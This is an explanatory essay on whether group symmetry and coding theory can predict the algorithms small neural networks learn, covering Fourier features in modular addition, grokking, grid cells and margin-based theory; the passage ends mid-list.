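# Can symmetry and coding theory predict the algorithms that neural networks learn?

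## The question and the mathematics behind it

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the shape of the formula, and a training procedure then changes the weights in small steps until the network gives few wrong answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so researchers who want to know it have to examine the network's internal workings. In several well-studied cases, the method they found looks odd. How much of that method could someone have predicted before training, from the structure of the task and from what makes a code good?

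Modular addition works like addition on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. The number at which the count starts again is called the modulus. A programmer would compute the result with one addition and, where needed, one subtraction of the modulus. Small neural networks trained on the same sums usually turn each number into sines and cosines and combine them.

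A rat crossing a dark room can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Some of the neurons involved fire at only one place each. More surprisingly, others, called grid cells, fire at many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Different groups of grid cells have lattices with different spacing.

So an artificial system and an animal both represent a simple quantity (a number, a position) as several repeating patterns. Symmetry is one possible explanation, because both tasks consist of combining steps, and mathematicians worked out more than a century ago which functions suit such tasks. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats arithmetic and tracking a body through space as instances of a single problem, in which a network receives a sequence of transformations and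 must output their combined effect. Coding theory offers another explanation. A brain or a network has limited resources and noisy parts, and under the efficient coding hypothesis its representations carry as much usable information as those resources allow. Perhaps neither explanation goes very far. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the algorithms that networks learn are "arbitrary and unpredictable", and their answer was mixed.

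### Groups and cosets

The symmetry argument depends on groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (a∘b)∘c equals a∘(b∘c). The set must contain an identity, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity.

The numbers 0 to 11 under clock addition meet these conditions. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7, because 5 + 7 = 12, which wraps round to 0. This is the cyclic group of order 12. Swapping the two numbers in a sum doesn't change the result (7 + 8 and 8 + 7 both give 3), and groups with this property are called commutative, or Abelian.

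The permutations of five objects form a group too, written S5. Its elements are the 120 ways of rearranging the objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. The order matters: swapping the contents of places 1 and 2 in ABCDE, then those of places 2 and 3, gives BCADE, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. Movements across a floor also form a group. Three metres east followed by two metres north is again a movement, standing still is the identity, and walking back is the inverse. This group is infinite, but it is commutative like the clock.

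The pattern of its combination table defines a group, whatever its elements are called. For example, multiplication modulo 5 on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same table as addition modulo 4, with the labels changed. Each of these numbers is a power of 2 modulo 5 (2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, and 2³ = 8, which wraps to 3), and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Multiplying 4 by 3 therefore gives the exponent 2 + 3 = 5, which wraps to 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, pointed out that a network which receives only arbitrary symbols cannot tell such tables apart. In their experiments modulo 97, subtraction and division did need about the same share of the table for training. Any prediction from symmetry must therefore hold for every task with the same table, however different the numbers look.

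Groups often contain smaller groups, called subgroups. On the 12-hour clock, the numbers {0, 3, 6, 9} are closed under addition and form a subgroup. Adding 1 to each number gives {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8, 11}. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup, and they divide the clock into three equal parts according to the remainder on division by 3.

In a non-commutative group, such as a group of permutations, a subgroup's left cosets can differ from its right cosets, as *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains with small examples. For instance, 24 permutations of five objects leave the fifth place unchanged. Doing any of these and then swapping places 1 and 5 always puts object 5 in place 1. Swapping first and then rearranging always puts object 1 in place 5, so the two orders give different sets of permutations. If a subgroup's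 left and right cosets are the same, the subgroup is called normal, and the cosets of two inputs determine the coset of their product. Every subgroup of a commutative group is normal. Apart from the trivial cases, the only normal subgroup of S5 is the set of 60 even permutations, those made from an even number of swaps. An even permutation followed by an odd one is always odd, which gives a useful partial answer to a network that has to find the whole product.

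### Representations and the Fourier transform

A network multiplies and adds numbers, so it needs some numerical stand-in for group elements. A representation assigns to each element g a matrix ρ(g) in such a way that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices:

ρ(g∘h) = ρ(g)ρ(h).

The clock face suggests one. Let each hour stand for a turn of 30 degrees. Then 7 is a turn of 210 degrees and 8 a turn of 240, together 450 degrees, which is one full turn and 90 degrees more, or 3 o'clock. A complex number of length 1 describes such a turn, so the matrices can be single numbers. The same works for other speeds of turning. For addition modulo n, the irreducible representations (irreps) are

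ρₖ(g) = exp(2πikg/n), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the pointer goes round while g runs once through the clock. Adding n to g adds k full turns, so the pointer returns to the same position when the numbers wrap. The required rule holds because exp(2πik(g + h)/n) is the product of exp(2πikg/n) and exp(2πikh/n). Setting k = 0 sends every element to 1, which gives the trivial irrep and carries no information about g.

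Some irreps do not distinguish all the elements. With n = 12 and k = 4, each step turns the pointer 120 degrees, so it has only three positions. Its position shows only the element's remainder modulo 3, which is equivalent to its coset of {0, 3, 6, 9}. With k = 3, it shows the remainder modulo 4.

Networks usually have real weights, and over the real numbers the frequencies k and n − k combine into one rotation of the plane, with entries cos(2πkg/n) and sin(2πkg/n). Researchers find these cosines and sines, called Fourier features, in trained networks. The 12-hour clock has five such rotations (k = 1 to 5), the trivial irrep, and one irrep that alternates between +1 and −1.

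"Irreducible" means that no choice of coordinates splits the matrices into smaller independent blocks. The 3 × 3 permutation matrices, for instance, are reducible. They all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so they split into a one-dimensional part and a two-dimensional part. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreps in this way.

Each irrep of a commutative group represents every element by a single complex number. Non-commutative groups also need matrices, because numbers give the same product in either order. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the matrices for the permutations of three objects. With ω = exp(2πi/3), moving all three objects round in a circle corresponds to the diagonal matrix with entries ω and ω⁻¹, and swapping two objects corresponds to the matrix that exchanges two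 coordinates. The product of these two matrices depends on their order, just as the result of the two permutations does. The permutations of five objects have seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of these dimensions add up to 120, the size of the group, and the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the group's size for every finite group.

The character of a representation is the trace of its matrices, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For a d-dimensional representation, it equals d when the matrix is the identity and is less than d otherwise. For the real rotation at frequency k, it is 2cos(2πkg/n), which peaks at g = 0. A character can therefore be used to test whether two elements match, by combining one with the inverse of the other and checking whether the trace is at its maximum.

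The Fourier transform now follows with little extra work. A function on the clock is a list of 12 values, one for each hour. The same list can be built out of waves:

f(g) = Σₖ f̂(k) exp(2πikg/n), with f̂(k) = (1/n) Σ_g f(g) exp(−2πikg/n).

This is the discrete Fourier transform, a change of basis in the usual linear-algebra sense. There are n waves for n values, and the waves are at right angles to each other because n equally spaced arrows round a circle add up to zero. For example, the function that is 1 on the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 and 0 elsewhere has only three nonzero coefficients out of twelve (k = 0, 4 and 8), each equal to 1/3.

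Other bases would describe the same functions, but the waves stand out for how they behave under shifts. Shifting f along the clock by s hours moves all its values, but it only multiplies the Fourier coefficient at each frequency k by exp(−2πiks/n), without mixing frequencies. A system that must apply all the shifts of the clock can therefore handle each frequency separately.

For a general finite group, irreps take the place of the waves and the coefficients become matrices:

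f̂(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g) ρ(g⁻¹), and f(g) = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(f̂(ρ)ρ(g)),

where |G| is the number of elements, d_ρ the dimension of ρ, and tr the trace. A function on S5 has 120 values, and its transform consists of seven square matrices with 120 entries in all. Shifts still leave the irreps separate, but within one matrix they mix the entries. This puts a limit on what symmetry can single out. It marks off a block of coordinates for each irrep, and inside a block of more than one dimension no particular set of axes is better than another.

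Any list of weights has a Fourier transform, so the important finding is that few of the coefficients are large. According to Chughtai and colleagues, before training, an irrep of dimension d accounts by chance for about d²/|G| of a network's input weights. For a four-dimensional irrep of S5, that is 16/120, or 13%. Only concentration well above this level is evidence that the network has learned the structure of the group.

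### From symbols to scores, and grokking

Most of these experiments give the network its inputs in one-hot form, where each symbol has its own coordinate. On the 12-hour clock, the number 7 is a list of twelve entries with a 1 in the place for 7 and zeros elsewhere. All pairs of these lists are equally far apart, so 7 is no closer to 8 than to 2, and the inputs contain no information about size or order. Power and colleagues describe their inputs as symbols "with no internal structure", so the network has to learn the structure from how the symbols combine.

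In the simplest design, a layer of hidden neurons lies between input and output. For inputs a and b, a hidden neuron looks up one weight for a and one for b, adds them, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ. A common choice for σ replaces negative values by zero (it goes by the name of ReLU), and theorists often prefer squaring. The neuron then contributes

w(c) · σ(u(a) + v(b))

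to the score of each possible answer c. The scores are also called logits, and the answer with the highest total wins. Its lead over the best wrong answer is the margin. The non-linear step is indispensable: Marchetti and colleagues prove that no linear map can do the task. With squaring it is easy to see what it adds, since (u + v)² contains the product 2uv, and a product of two waves can depend on a and b jointly in a way that a sum cannot.

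One-hot input also makes the trained network easier to analyze. The weights u, v and w each hold one number for every group element, so each is a function on the group, and the Fourier transform applies to it directly.

Researchers train the network on part of the combination table and test it on the rest. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported a strange result from training a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They named this generalisation long after memorisation *grokking*.

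The researchers deliberately produced that extreme case by leaving out weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. On S5, weight decay cut the data needed by more than half compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. The long delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose closer together. So a task's group structure does not by itself determine whether grokking occurs. Generalisation does not require a group operation either, since the networks also learned a rule that switches between division and subtraction depending on whether the second number is odd. But they failed to generalise on one cubic formula even when trained on 95% of the table.

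In the same experiments, Power and colleagues plotted the networks' output weights and found an early hint of what the networks had learned. The numbers in modular addition formed circular arrangements, and the permutations in S5 formed clusters, each of which was a coset.

### The Chinese remainder theorem

Waves of different frequency are one way of spreading a number over several repeating patterns. Remainders are another, and much older. By the Chinese remainder theorem, whose earliest known statement is in a Chinese manuscript of the third to fifth century, the remainders of a whole number for several moduli determine its remainder for their product, provided no two of the moduli share a factor. Since 3 and 4 share none, each number from 0 to 11 has its own pair of remainders:

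| | remainder 0 mod 4 | remainder 1 mod 4 | remainder 2 mod 4 | remainder 3 mod 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **remainder 0 mod 3** | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| **remainder 1 mod 3** | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| **remainder 2 mod 3** | 8 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

We can add 7 and 8 on the clock using their remainders modulo 3 and 4, which are (1, 3) for 7 and (2, 0) for 8. Modulo 3, 1 + 2 = 3, which wraps to 0. Modulo 4, 3 + 0 = 3. The pair (0, 3) belongs to the number 3, which is the correct answer. The two sums are computed independently, with no carrying between them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the last step in terms of cosets. The remainder modulo 3 narrows the answer to {0, 3, 6, 9}, the remainder modulo 4 narrows it to {3, 7, 11}, and the only number in both sets is 3.

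The code fails when the moduli share a factor greater than 1. For example, 2 and 6 also multiply to 12, but 3 and 9 both leave remainders (1, 3), so they have the same code. A prime modulus such as 97 can't be split into smaller factors, so the exact theorem doesn't help there, and whatever networks do with a prime modulus must be at most a looser version of it.

A residue code stores a quantity as its remainders for several periods. With periods 3 and 4, the number 3 is stored as (0, 3). If noise changes this to (1, 3), the stored number becomes 7. Storing an extra remainder makes it possible to detect such errors. Suppose the code also stores the remainder modulo 5, but the numbers still run only from 0 to 11. The number 3 is now (0, 3, 3), and the same error gives (1, 3, 3), which represents 43. This is out of range, so it must be an error. Any other single wrong remainder also gives a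 number out of range. Coding theory studies this tradeoff between storing less and protecting against errors.

### Grid cells and place cells

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, one synapse away from the hippocampus. Researchers have reported them in rodents, bats, monkeys and humans. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any corner point of a lattice of equilateral triangles. According to *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (2014), the lattice stays the same whatever the animal's speed and direction. A cell's grid has a spacing, an orientation and a phase, which is its offset relative to the room. Neighbouring cells share spacing and orientation but differ in phase, so together they cover the whole floor. A set of cells with a common lattice is called a module, and *Correlations and Functional Connections in a Population of Grid Cells* (2015) describes how the spacing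 increases in steps from one module to the next. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) describes the modules together as a population code for the animal's position. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, each fire in one or a few locations with no repeating pattern, and the locations of different place cells have no apparent relation to each other. A new environment activates a different combination of place cells, while grid cells stay active and their grids mostly keep their positions relative to one another.

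### Basis, selection and mechanism

"Predicting the algorithm" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the others.

The *basis* is the set of functions in which a system represents its inputs. For clock addition, symmetry predicts the waves exp(2πikg/n), and for permutations it predicts the entries of the irreps. For movement across a floor, the corresponding functions are plane waves, which are ripples that run in a single direction. Grid cells fit this fairly well. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses the standard idealised model, in which a grid cell's firing pattern is the sum of three plane waves.

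*Selection* concerns which of these functions the system uses, and how many. The symmetry of a 97-hour clock allows 48 real frequencies besides the trivial one and does not favour any of them, since relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. The freedom to move in the plane likewise does not dictate three waves, a lattice of triangles, or any particular spacing between modules. If anything settles these matters, it must be the demands of coding, the training procedure, or chance. Chughtai and colleagues separated the basis from selection in their networks, calling it weak universality if networks share general principles and strong universality if they share the same particular features. Their networks all appeared to use irreps, which supports a prediction about the basis. But the choice of irreps, their number and the order in which they emerged varied with the random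 starting point, which counts against a prediction about selection.

The *mechanism* is the way the system combines its features to get an answer. Two systems can use the same waves but combine them differently. Researchers have disagreed about the mechanism in networks that work with permutations of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks multiply representation matrices, but Stander and colleagues recreated the same set-up and concluded that the networks sort permutations by coset. Both conclusions are consistent with weights that have few large Fourier coefficients, because a function that is constant on cosets can also have few large coefficients, as in the example of the multiples of 3 on the clock face.

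## How a small network adds on a clock, and whether that is strange

Researchers have worked out a network's method in more detail for clock addition than for any other task. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum analyzed how one small trained network does it and posted their findings online. The full paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), repeated the analysis on more networks.

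The clock had 113 hours, so there were 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The training set contained 30% of them, or about 3,830. The network was a one-layer transformer that received three symbols: the two numbers, in one-hot form, and an equals sign. An embedding table replaced each number with a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then copied information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depended on the numbers. This information then passed through 512 hidden ReLU neurons, and a last set of weights turned their outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

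Training ran for 40,000 passes through the training set, with strong weight decay. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other 70% of sums rose to near 100% only after about 10,000 passes, a delay known as grokking.

### The method, step by step

For a frequency k, a pointer turns through the angle w = 2πk/113 at each step. The embedding table stores the coordinates of the pointer's tip, which are cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second, b. Storing them is easy because, with one-hot inputs, a table can hold any function of the number.

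The attention heads and hidden neurons then work out where the pointer ends up after both turns. They use the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This is the hard part, because it requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. The network does this in its attention heads and its ReLU neurons. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads form products this way, each at a single frequency, while the other two mainly amplify the embedded waves. The ReLU neurons also form products, because applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves introduces product terms, much as squaring the sum does.

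The output weights then turn the pointer back by c steps, for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store, so this step needs no further products of inputs. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because the pointer wraps round. The network does this calculation at several frequencies and adds the scores.

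### Nine plus seven on a 13-hour clock

A smaller clock and a single frequency, k = 1, are enough to see this work. With 13 hours, each hour is a turn of 27.69 degrees. The number 9 becomes an angle of 249.23 degrees, with cosine −0.355 and sine −0.935. The number 7 becomes 193.85 degrees, with cosine −0.971 and sine −0.239. The identities give the position after both turns:

cosine: (−0.355)(−0.971) − (−0.935)(−0.239) = 0.121

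sine: (−0.935)(−0.971) + (−0.355)(−0.239) = 0.993

A pointer with these coordinates is at 83.08 degrees, three hours past the top. The candidate c = 3 has the same cosine and sine, so its score is 0.121² + 0.993², which is 1 apart from rounding. The candidate c = 4 has cosine −0.355 and sine 0.935, so its score is (0.121)(−0.355) + (0.993)(0.935), or 0.885. The full list is symmetrical around the right answer:

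| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 0 and 6 | 12 and 7 | 11 and 8 | 10 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 1 | 0.885 | 0.568 | 0.121 | −0.355 | −0.749 | −0.971 |

The right answer has a margin of 0.115. On a 113-hour clock, any single frequency gives a margin of less than 0.002, but combining several frequencies widens it.

### The evidence

The first sign that the network does this is how few frequencies it uses. A 113-hour clock has 56 real frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found that only six had noticeable weight in the embedding table, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the map from hidden neurons to scores almost completely, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of the map's size.

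The angle-addition identity for cos(w(a + b)) also requires the products cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) to have equal and opposite weights. At frequency 14 the measured weights were 44.6 and −43.6, and at the other four frequencies the sizes also agreed to within a tenth. Weights could be wavy without matching in this way.

The researchers then deleted parts of the calculation, a test called ablation, and measured the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

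Ablation is stronger evidence than a resemblance between weights and waves, because it shows that the scores depend on the waves. The account of the individual neurons is less complete. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in output, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but the other 79 fit less well. The result also doesn't show that every network multiplies its waves in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that other researchers later named the procedure the "clock" algorithm and found networks that use an alternative called "pizza".

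Four more networks, which differed from the original only in their random starting point, used the same procedure. Each had three or four frequencies, and no two had the same set.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could trace how the method formed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, deleting the five frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training sums, so it was already using them, even though its results on new sums had not improved. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised material, and the results on new sums suddenly got better. The sudden improvement seen in grokking therefore comes from a gradual change inside the network. The researchers wrote that they still had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

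### Natural or strange?

Nanda and Lieberum stressed that they had not designed or expected this algorithm, and said they discovered it only by examining the weights.

About nine and a half months later, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed. *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition* warned casual readers that one-hot inputs change what the task is. On the 13-hour clock, the list for 9 is a spike at the hour 9, the list for 7 is a spike at 7, and the network must produce a spike at 3. The standard operation that does this is convolution:

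(f ∗ g)(t) = Σₛ f(t − s) g(s)

With these two spikes, a term of the sum is nonzero only if s = 7 and t − s = 9, so t = 16, which wraps round to 3. The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency. Apart from a constant factor, the spike at 9 becomes exp(−2πik·9/13) and the spike at 7 becomes exp(−2πik·7/13). Their product is exp(−2πik·16/13), which is the transform of a spike at 3. The Fourier basis is essentially the only one that simplifies every convolution this way, so it is the natural choice for a mathematician. The author added that these were quick thoughts and might be wrong.

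One reader objected that the argument would also apply to ordinary addition, which is a convolution too when the numbers are one-hot. But the reader expected networks trained on sums that never wrap round to represent numbers by their size, and said there was some evidence for this.

The wrapping matters because it rules out representing numbers by size, at least as something the network can simply add. Such a representation needs a function f with f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). On the number line, f(a) = a works. On a 13-hour clock, adding 1 thirteen times leads back to 0, so 13·f(1) must equal f(0), which is 0, and f is then zero everywhere. Ordinary addition allows either sizes or waves, so the group explains the use of waves here more than the convolution does.

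Others in the discussion thought the method seemed natural even without advanced mathematics, since teachers already explain modular arithmetic with clocks. The sines and cosines are the coordinates of the hand's tip. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly describes the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. The comparison with a clock is imperfect, because a pupil reads the answer off a single dial, whereas the network uses five hands that turn at different speeds and scores all 113 possible answers.

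One way a network's method can be strange is by being unlike a person's, and philosophers have discussed this in larger models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model which replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit has achieved a form of understanding, but that language models still diverge from human cognition because they run many different kinds of mechanism in parallel. The symmetry argument depends on whether a method is predictable, which it can be even if it is unlike ours.

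### The hindsight objection

Another reader of the post compared the reasoning to a story about a professor who calls a step in a proof trivial, begins to doubt it, leaves to think, and returns ten minutes later to confirm that it is trivial. The reader would have been far more impressed if someone had used that reasoning to predict a network's algorithm in advance.

The post's author replied that theory usually has to start from known results. Finding a framework in which a result looks natural is a step towards predicting the next one, the author argued, and it makes little sense to dismiss that step because no prediction has followed yet. The author also mentioned Nanda's report that another researcher had roughly predicted the algorithm. According to a comment elsewhere in the discussion, that researcher had asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. The critic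 accepted much of this and came to think the post more useful.

I think the objection still holds as a point about evidence. The mathematics of convolution is much older than the experiment, so someone could have derived the Fourier basis from it beforehand. But there were other reasonable guesses in 2022. The network might have represented numbers by size and subtracted 113 when necessary, as a programmer would, or found a patchwork of partial rules. It is easy to pick the right theorem once you know the answer. The anecdote about the other researcher would be stronger evidence if there were a dated record of the guess.

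### What a real prediction must contain

A real prediction about a network's algorithm must be specific, dated before the experiment, and possible to prove wrong. "The network will use Fourier features" is too vague, because any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves. A better prediction might be that ten or fewer of the 56 frequencies will carry 95% of the embedding weight, which a flat spectrum would refute.

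The convolution argument falls short of this both in its date and in how much it determines. It specifies the basis, but not which frequencies the network uses (five out of 56) or the mechanism by which it uses them.

Multiplication is a harder test of the symmetry argument. The nonzero numbers modulo 113 form a group under multiplication that matches addition modulo 112, just as multiplication modulo 5 matches addition modulo 4. Symmetry therefore predicts waves in the exponents of the numbers (their discrete logarithms), and these waves look irregular when plotted against the numbers themselves. Earlier researchers had applied the ordinary Fourier transform to networks trained on multiplication and found weight spread over many frequencies, which suggested that networks multiply by a different and less interpretable method.

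*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer trained on products modulo 113, using the Fourier transform of the multiplicative group instead. In that basis, the embedding is sparse and the neurons cluster cleanly by frequency. The network multiplies by adding exponents. This counts in favour of symmetry, because the theory picked out one particular basis and the weights could have looked just as disordered there. However, the paper explains a known puzzle rather than confirming a prediction published beforehand.

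### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Some theorists now want predictions of this kind for deep learning in general. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory resembling mechanics in physics is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They say it should make falsifiable, quantitative predictions about the training process, the final weights and the hidden representations (the patterns of activity inside a network). They also want every major development to come with a simple, repeatable experiment, and the theory to state explicitly where it stops applying.

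Their most practical success is a theory of very wide networks that gives a rule for adjusting the size of the training steps as a network gets wider. Engineers can therefore find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one.

In the study of representations, observation has tended to come before theory. In 2020, for example, researchers noticed that when an image classifier finishes training, its internal representations of each category cluster tightly around an average, and the averages are all equally far apart. Theorists later explained why. Simon and colleagues describe Fourier features as another discovery that prompted theory, including proofs that training reaches the Fourier basis under certain assumptions. They see nothing wrong with this order, and point out that many laws of physics, such as Kepler's and Boyle's, were observed as regularities before anyone could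 derive them.

It is less clear how much we can learn about their larger claim from clock addition. They list modular arithmetic among the settings simple enough for exact analysis, but they also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. A one-layer network with 113 symbols is both small and handcrafted, so a correct or failed prediction about it would be weak evidence about whether the theory holds for large models.

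Critics also say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning, one of several objections discussed in *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of the paper. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both. A commenter on the review doubted that the theory of data is far enough along to make claims that are easy to falsify. It is hard to say how a theorist could predict from the tasks' loss functions alone that writing Python is more like writing Ruby than like designing a jet turbine, even though anyone can see that it is. Clock addition doesn't have this problem, because the combination table contains all the data and a theorist can write down its symmetry group before training starts.

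## Does symmetry force the Fourier basis?

The symmetry argument for clock addition has four premises:

1. The inputs are symbols without order.
2. The target commutes with shifts. If one of the numbers goes up by s, the answer goes up by s too.
3. The Fourier transform simplifies every operation that commutes with shifts, and no other basis does.
4. Training prefers solutions that are simple in this basis.

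One-hot encoding gives the inputs no order. If the starting weights are also random, renaming the hours doesn't change the chances of any outcome, so any order in the trained weights must come from the table. The claims about shifts are ordinary mathematics. Most of the theoretical work since 2023 has addressed the harder question of which solutions training tends to produce.

### From shifts to waves

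Write S for the operation that moves a function on an n-hour clock forward by one hour:

(Sf)(t) = f(t − 1).

Adding b to a number moves its one-hot spike b hours along the clock, so "add b" acts on one-hot lists as the matrix Sᵇ, or S applied b times. These matrices all commute because addition on the clock is commutative.

Now look for a function q that a shift only multiplies by a constant, so that Sq = λq. (Mathematicians call q an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue.) After n shifts the function is back where it started, so λⁿ = 1. Exactly n numbers satisfy this, namely λ = exp(−2πik/n) for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The equation also says that q(t − 1) = λq(t), and following it round the clock one hour at a time gives, apart from a constant,

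q(t) = exp(2πikt/n).

This is the Fourier wave at frequency k. On a four-hour clock, for example, the wave with k = 1 has the values 1, i, −1, −i. A shift by one hour turns them into −i, 1, i, −1, which is the original list multiplied by −i. Since the n eigenvalues are all different, each belongs to a single wave, and no other basis has this property.

A convolution is a weighted sum of shifts:

f ∗ g = Σₛ g(s) Sˢf.

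Each Sˢ multiplies the wave at frequency k by exp(−2πiks/n), so the convolution multiplies it by Σₛ g(s) exp(−2πiks/n), which is n·ĝ(k). Every convolution therefore has a diagonal matrix in the Fourier basis. This includes every linear operation that commutes with shifts, because such an operation is a convolution: its effect on the spike at 0 determines its effect on every other spike.

If the group is not commutative, its shifts don't commute either, so a change of basis can only separate them into blocks for each irreducible representation.

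### What the task leaves open

None of this forces a network to use waves. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) considers the functions of a and b that depend only on a + b modulo a prime p and average to zero. They form a space of p − 1 dimensions, which the waves span. Indicator functions also span it, once the average of each is subtracted. There is one for each answer c, equal to 1 when a + b = c modulo p and 0 otherwise. The target can be written using either set, so the target alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

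Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, go further and write down a network that gets every sum right without any concentration on a few frequencies. It has two neurons for each pair (a, b), both with squaring as their non-linear step. One responds to the sum of two spikes, at a and at b, and the other to their difference. Subtracting the squares gives

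¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²] = xy,

where x is 1 if the first input is a, and y is 1 if the second input is b. The result is 1 for that one pair and 0 for all the others, so the two neurons can store the answer to a single sum. For p = 71 this takes 10,082 neurons. It works for any table at all, including one that someone filled in at random, and its weights are spikes, which have the same power at every frequency.

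At least two kinds of network do clock addition perfectly, so if training reliably produces the kind that uses waves, something in the training must favour it.

### Invariance

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) attributes the waves to invariance. A network is invariant to a group if its output stays the same when any element of the group acts on the input. For example, a rotation-invariant image classifier gives an image the same label after it is rotated.

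The simplest case is a single neuron that receives a signal x on the clock and computes |Σ_g W(g)x(g)|². Suppose shifting the signal never changes the output. Shifting the signal has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights must compute the same function as the originals. For this neuron, two lists of weights compute the same function only if they differ by a constant factor of size 1, so SW = λW, and W is a wave by the argument above. The general theorem covers all finite groups. Under its conditions, each component of an invariant model's weights is an irrep up to a linear transformation. If the weights are also orthogonal and of equal length, together they make up the whole Fourier transform.

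The theorem needs complex weights, which few networks have. With real weights, λ could only be +1 or −1, so this neuron's weights would have to stay constant or alternate in sign from hour to hour. Marchetti and colleagues list a version for real numbers as future work. They also assume invariance and don't show that training produces it. In their experiments, the training objective rewarded invariance and orthogonal weights, the theorem's two conditions. The networks then recovered the complete combination tables of three small groups, one of them non-commutative. This is good evidence that the weights of an invariant network reveal its group, but weaker evidence that networks learn waves when training doesn't reward invariance.

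Addition is also a different task, because a network that adds must not be invariant. If one input moves by an hour, the answer must also move by an hour.

### Margins

For addition itself, the earliest results were constructions. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov wrote down formulas for the weights of two-layer networks with squaring that solve the task. In the version that Morwani and colleagues use, each neuron has one frequency, with w = 2πk/p, and two phases φ and ψ. Its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

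[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)]² · cos(wc + φ + ψ).

The square contains 2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + ψ), which includes the term cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). Multiplying this term by the output wave gives ½cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest at the right answer. φ and ψ drop out here only because the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. All the other terms still contain the phases, so they cancel in a sum over many neurons with different phases.

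Trained networks can come very close to Gromov's formula. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a network that learned compositional arithmetic and found that one of the network's neurons matched the formula at frequency 11 almost perfectly across all pairs of inputs.

A construction shows that a solution exists. Morwani and colleagues wanted to know why networks prefer it, and their answer was the margin of the right answer. A network can widen its margin just by making all its weights larger, so the fair comparison is between networks with the same total weight. Their theorem assumes

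- one hidden layer with squaring and at least 4(p − 1) neurons,
- the full table of sums modulo a prime p, and
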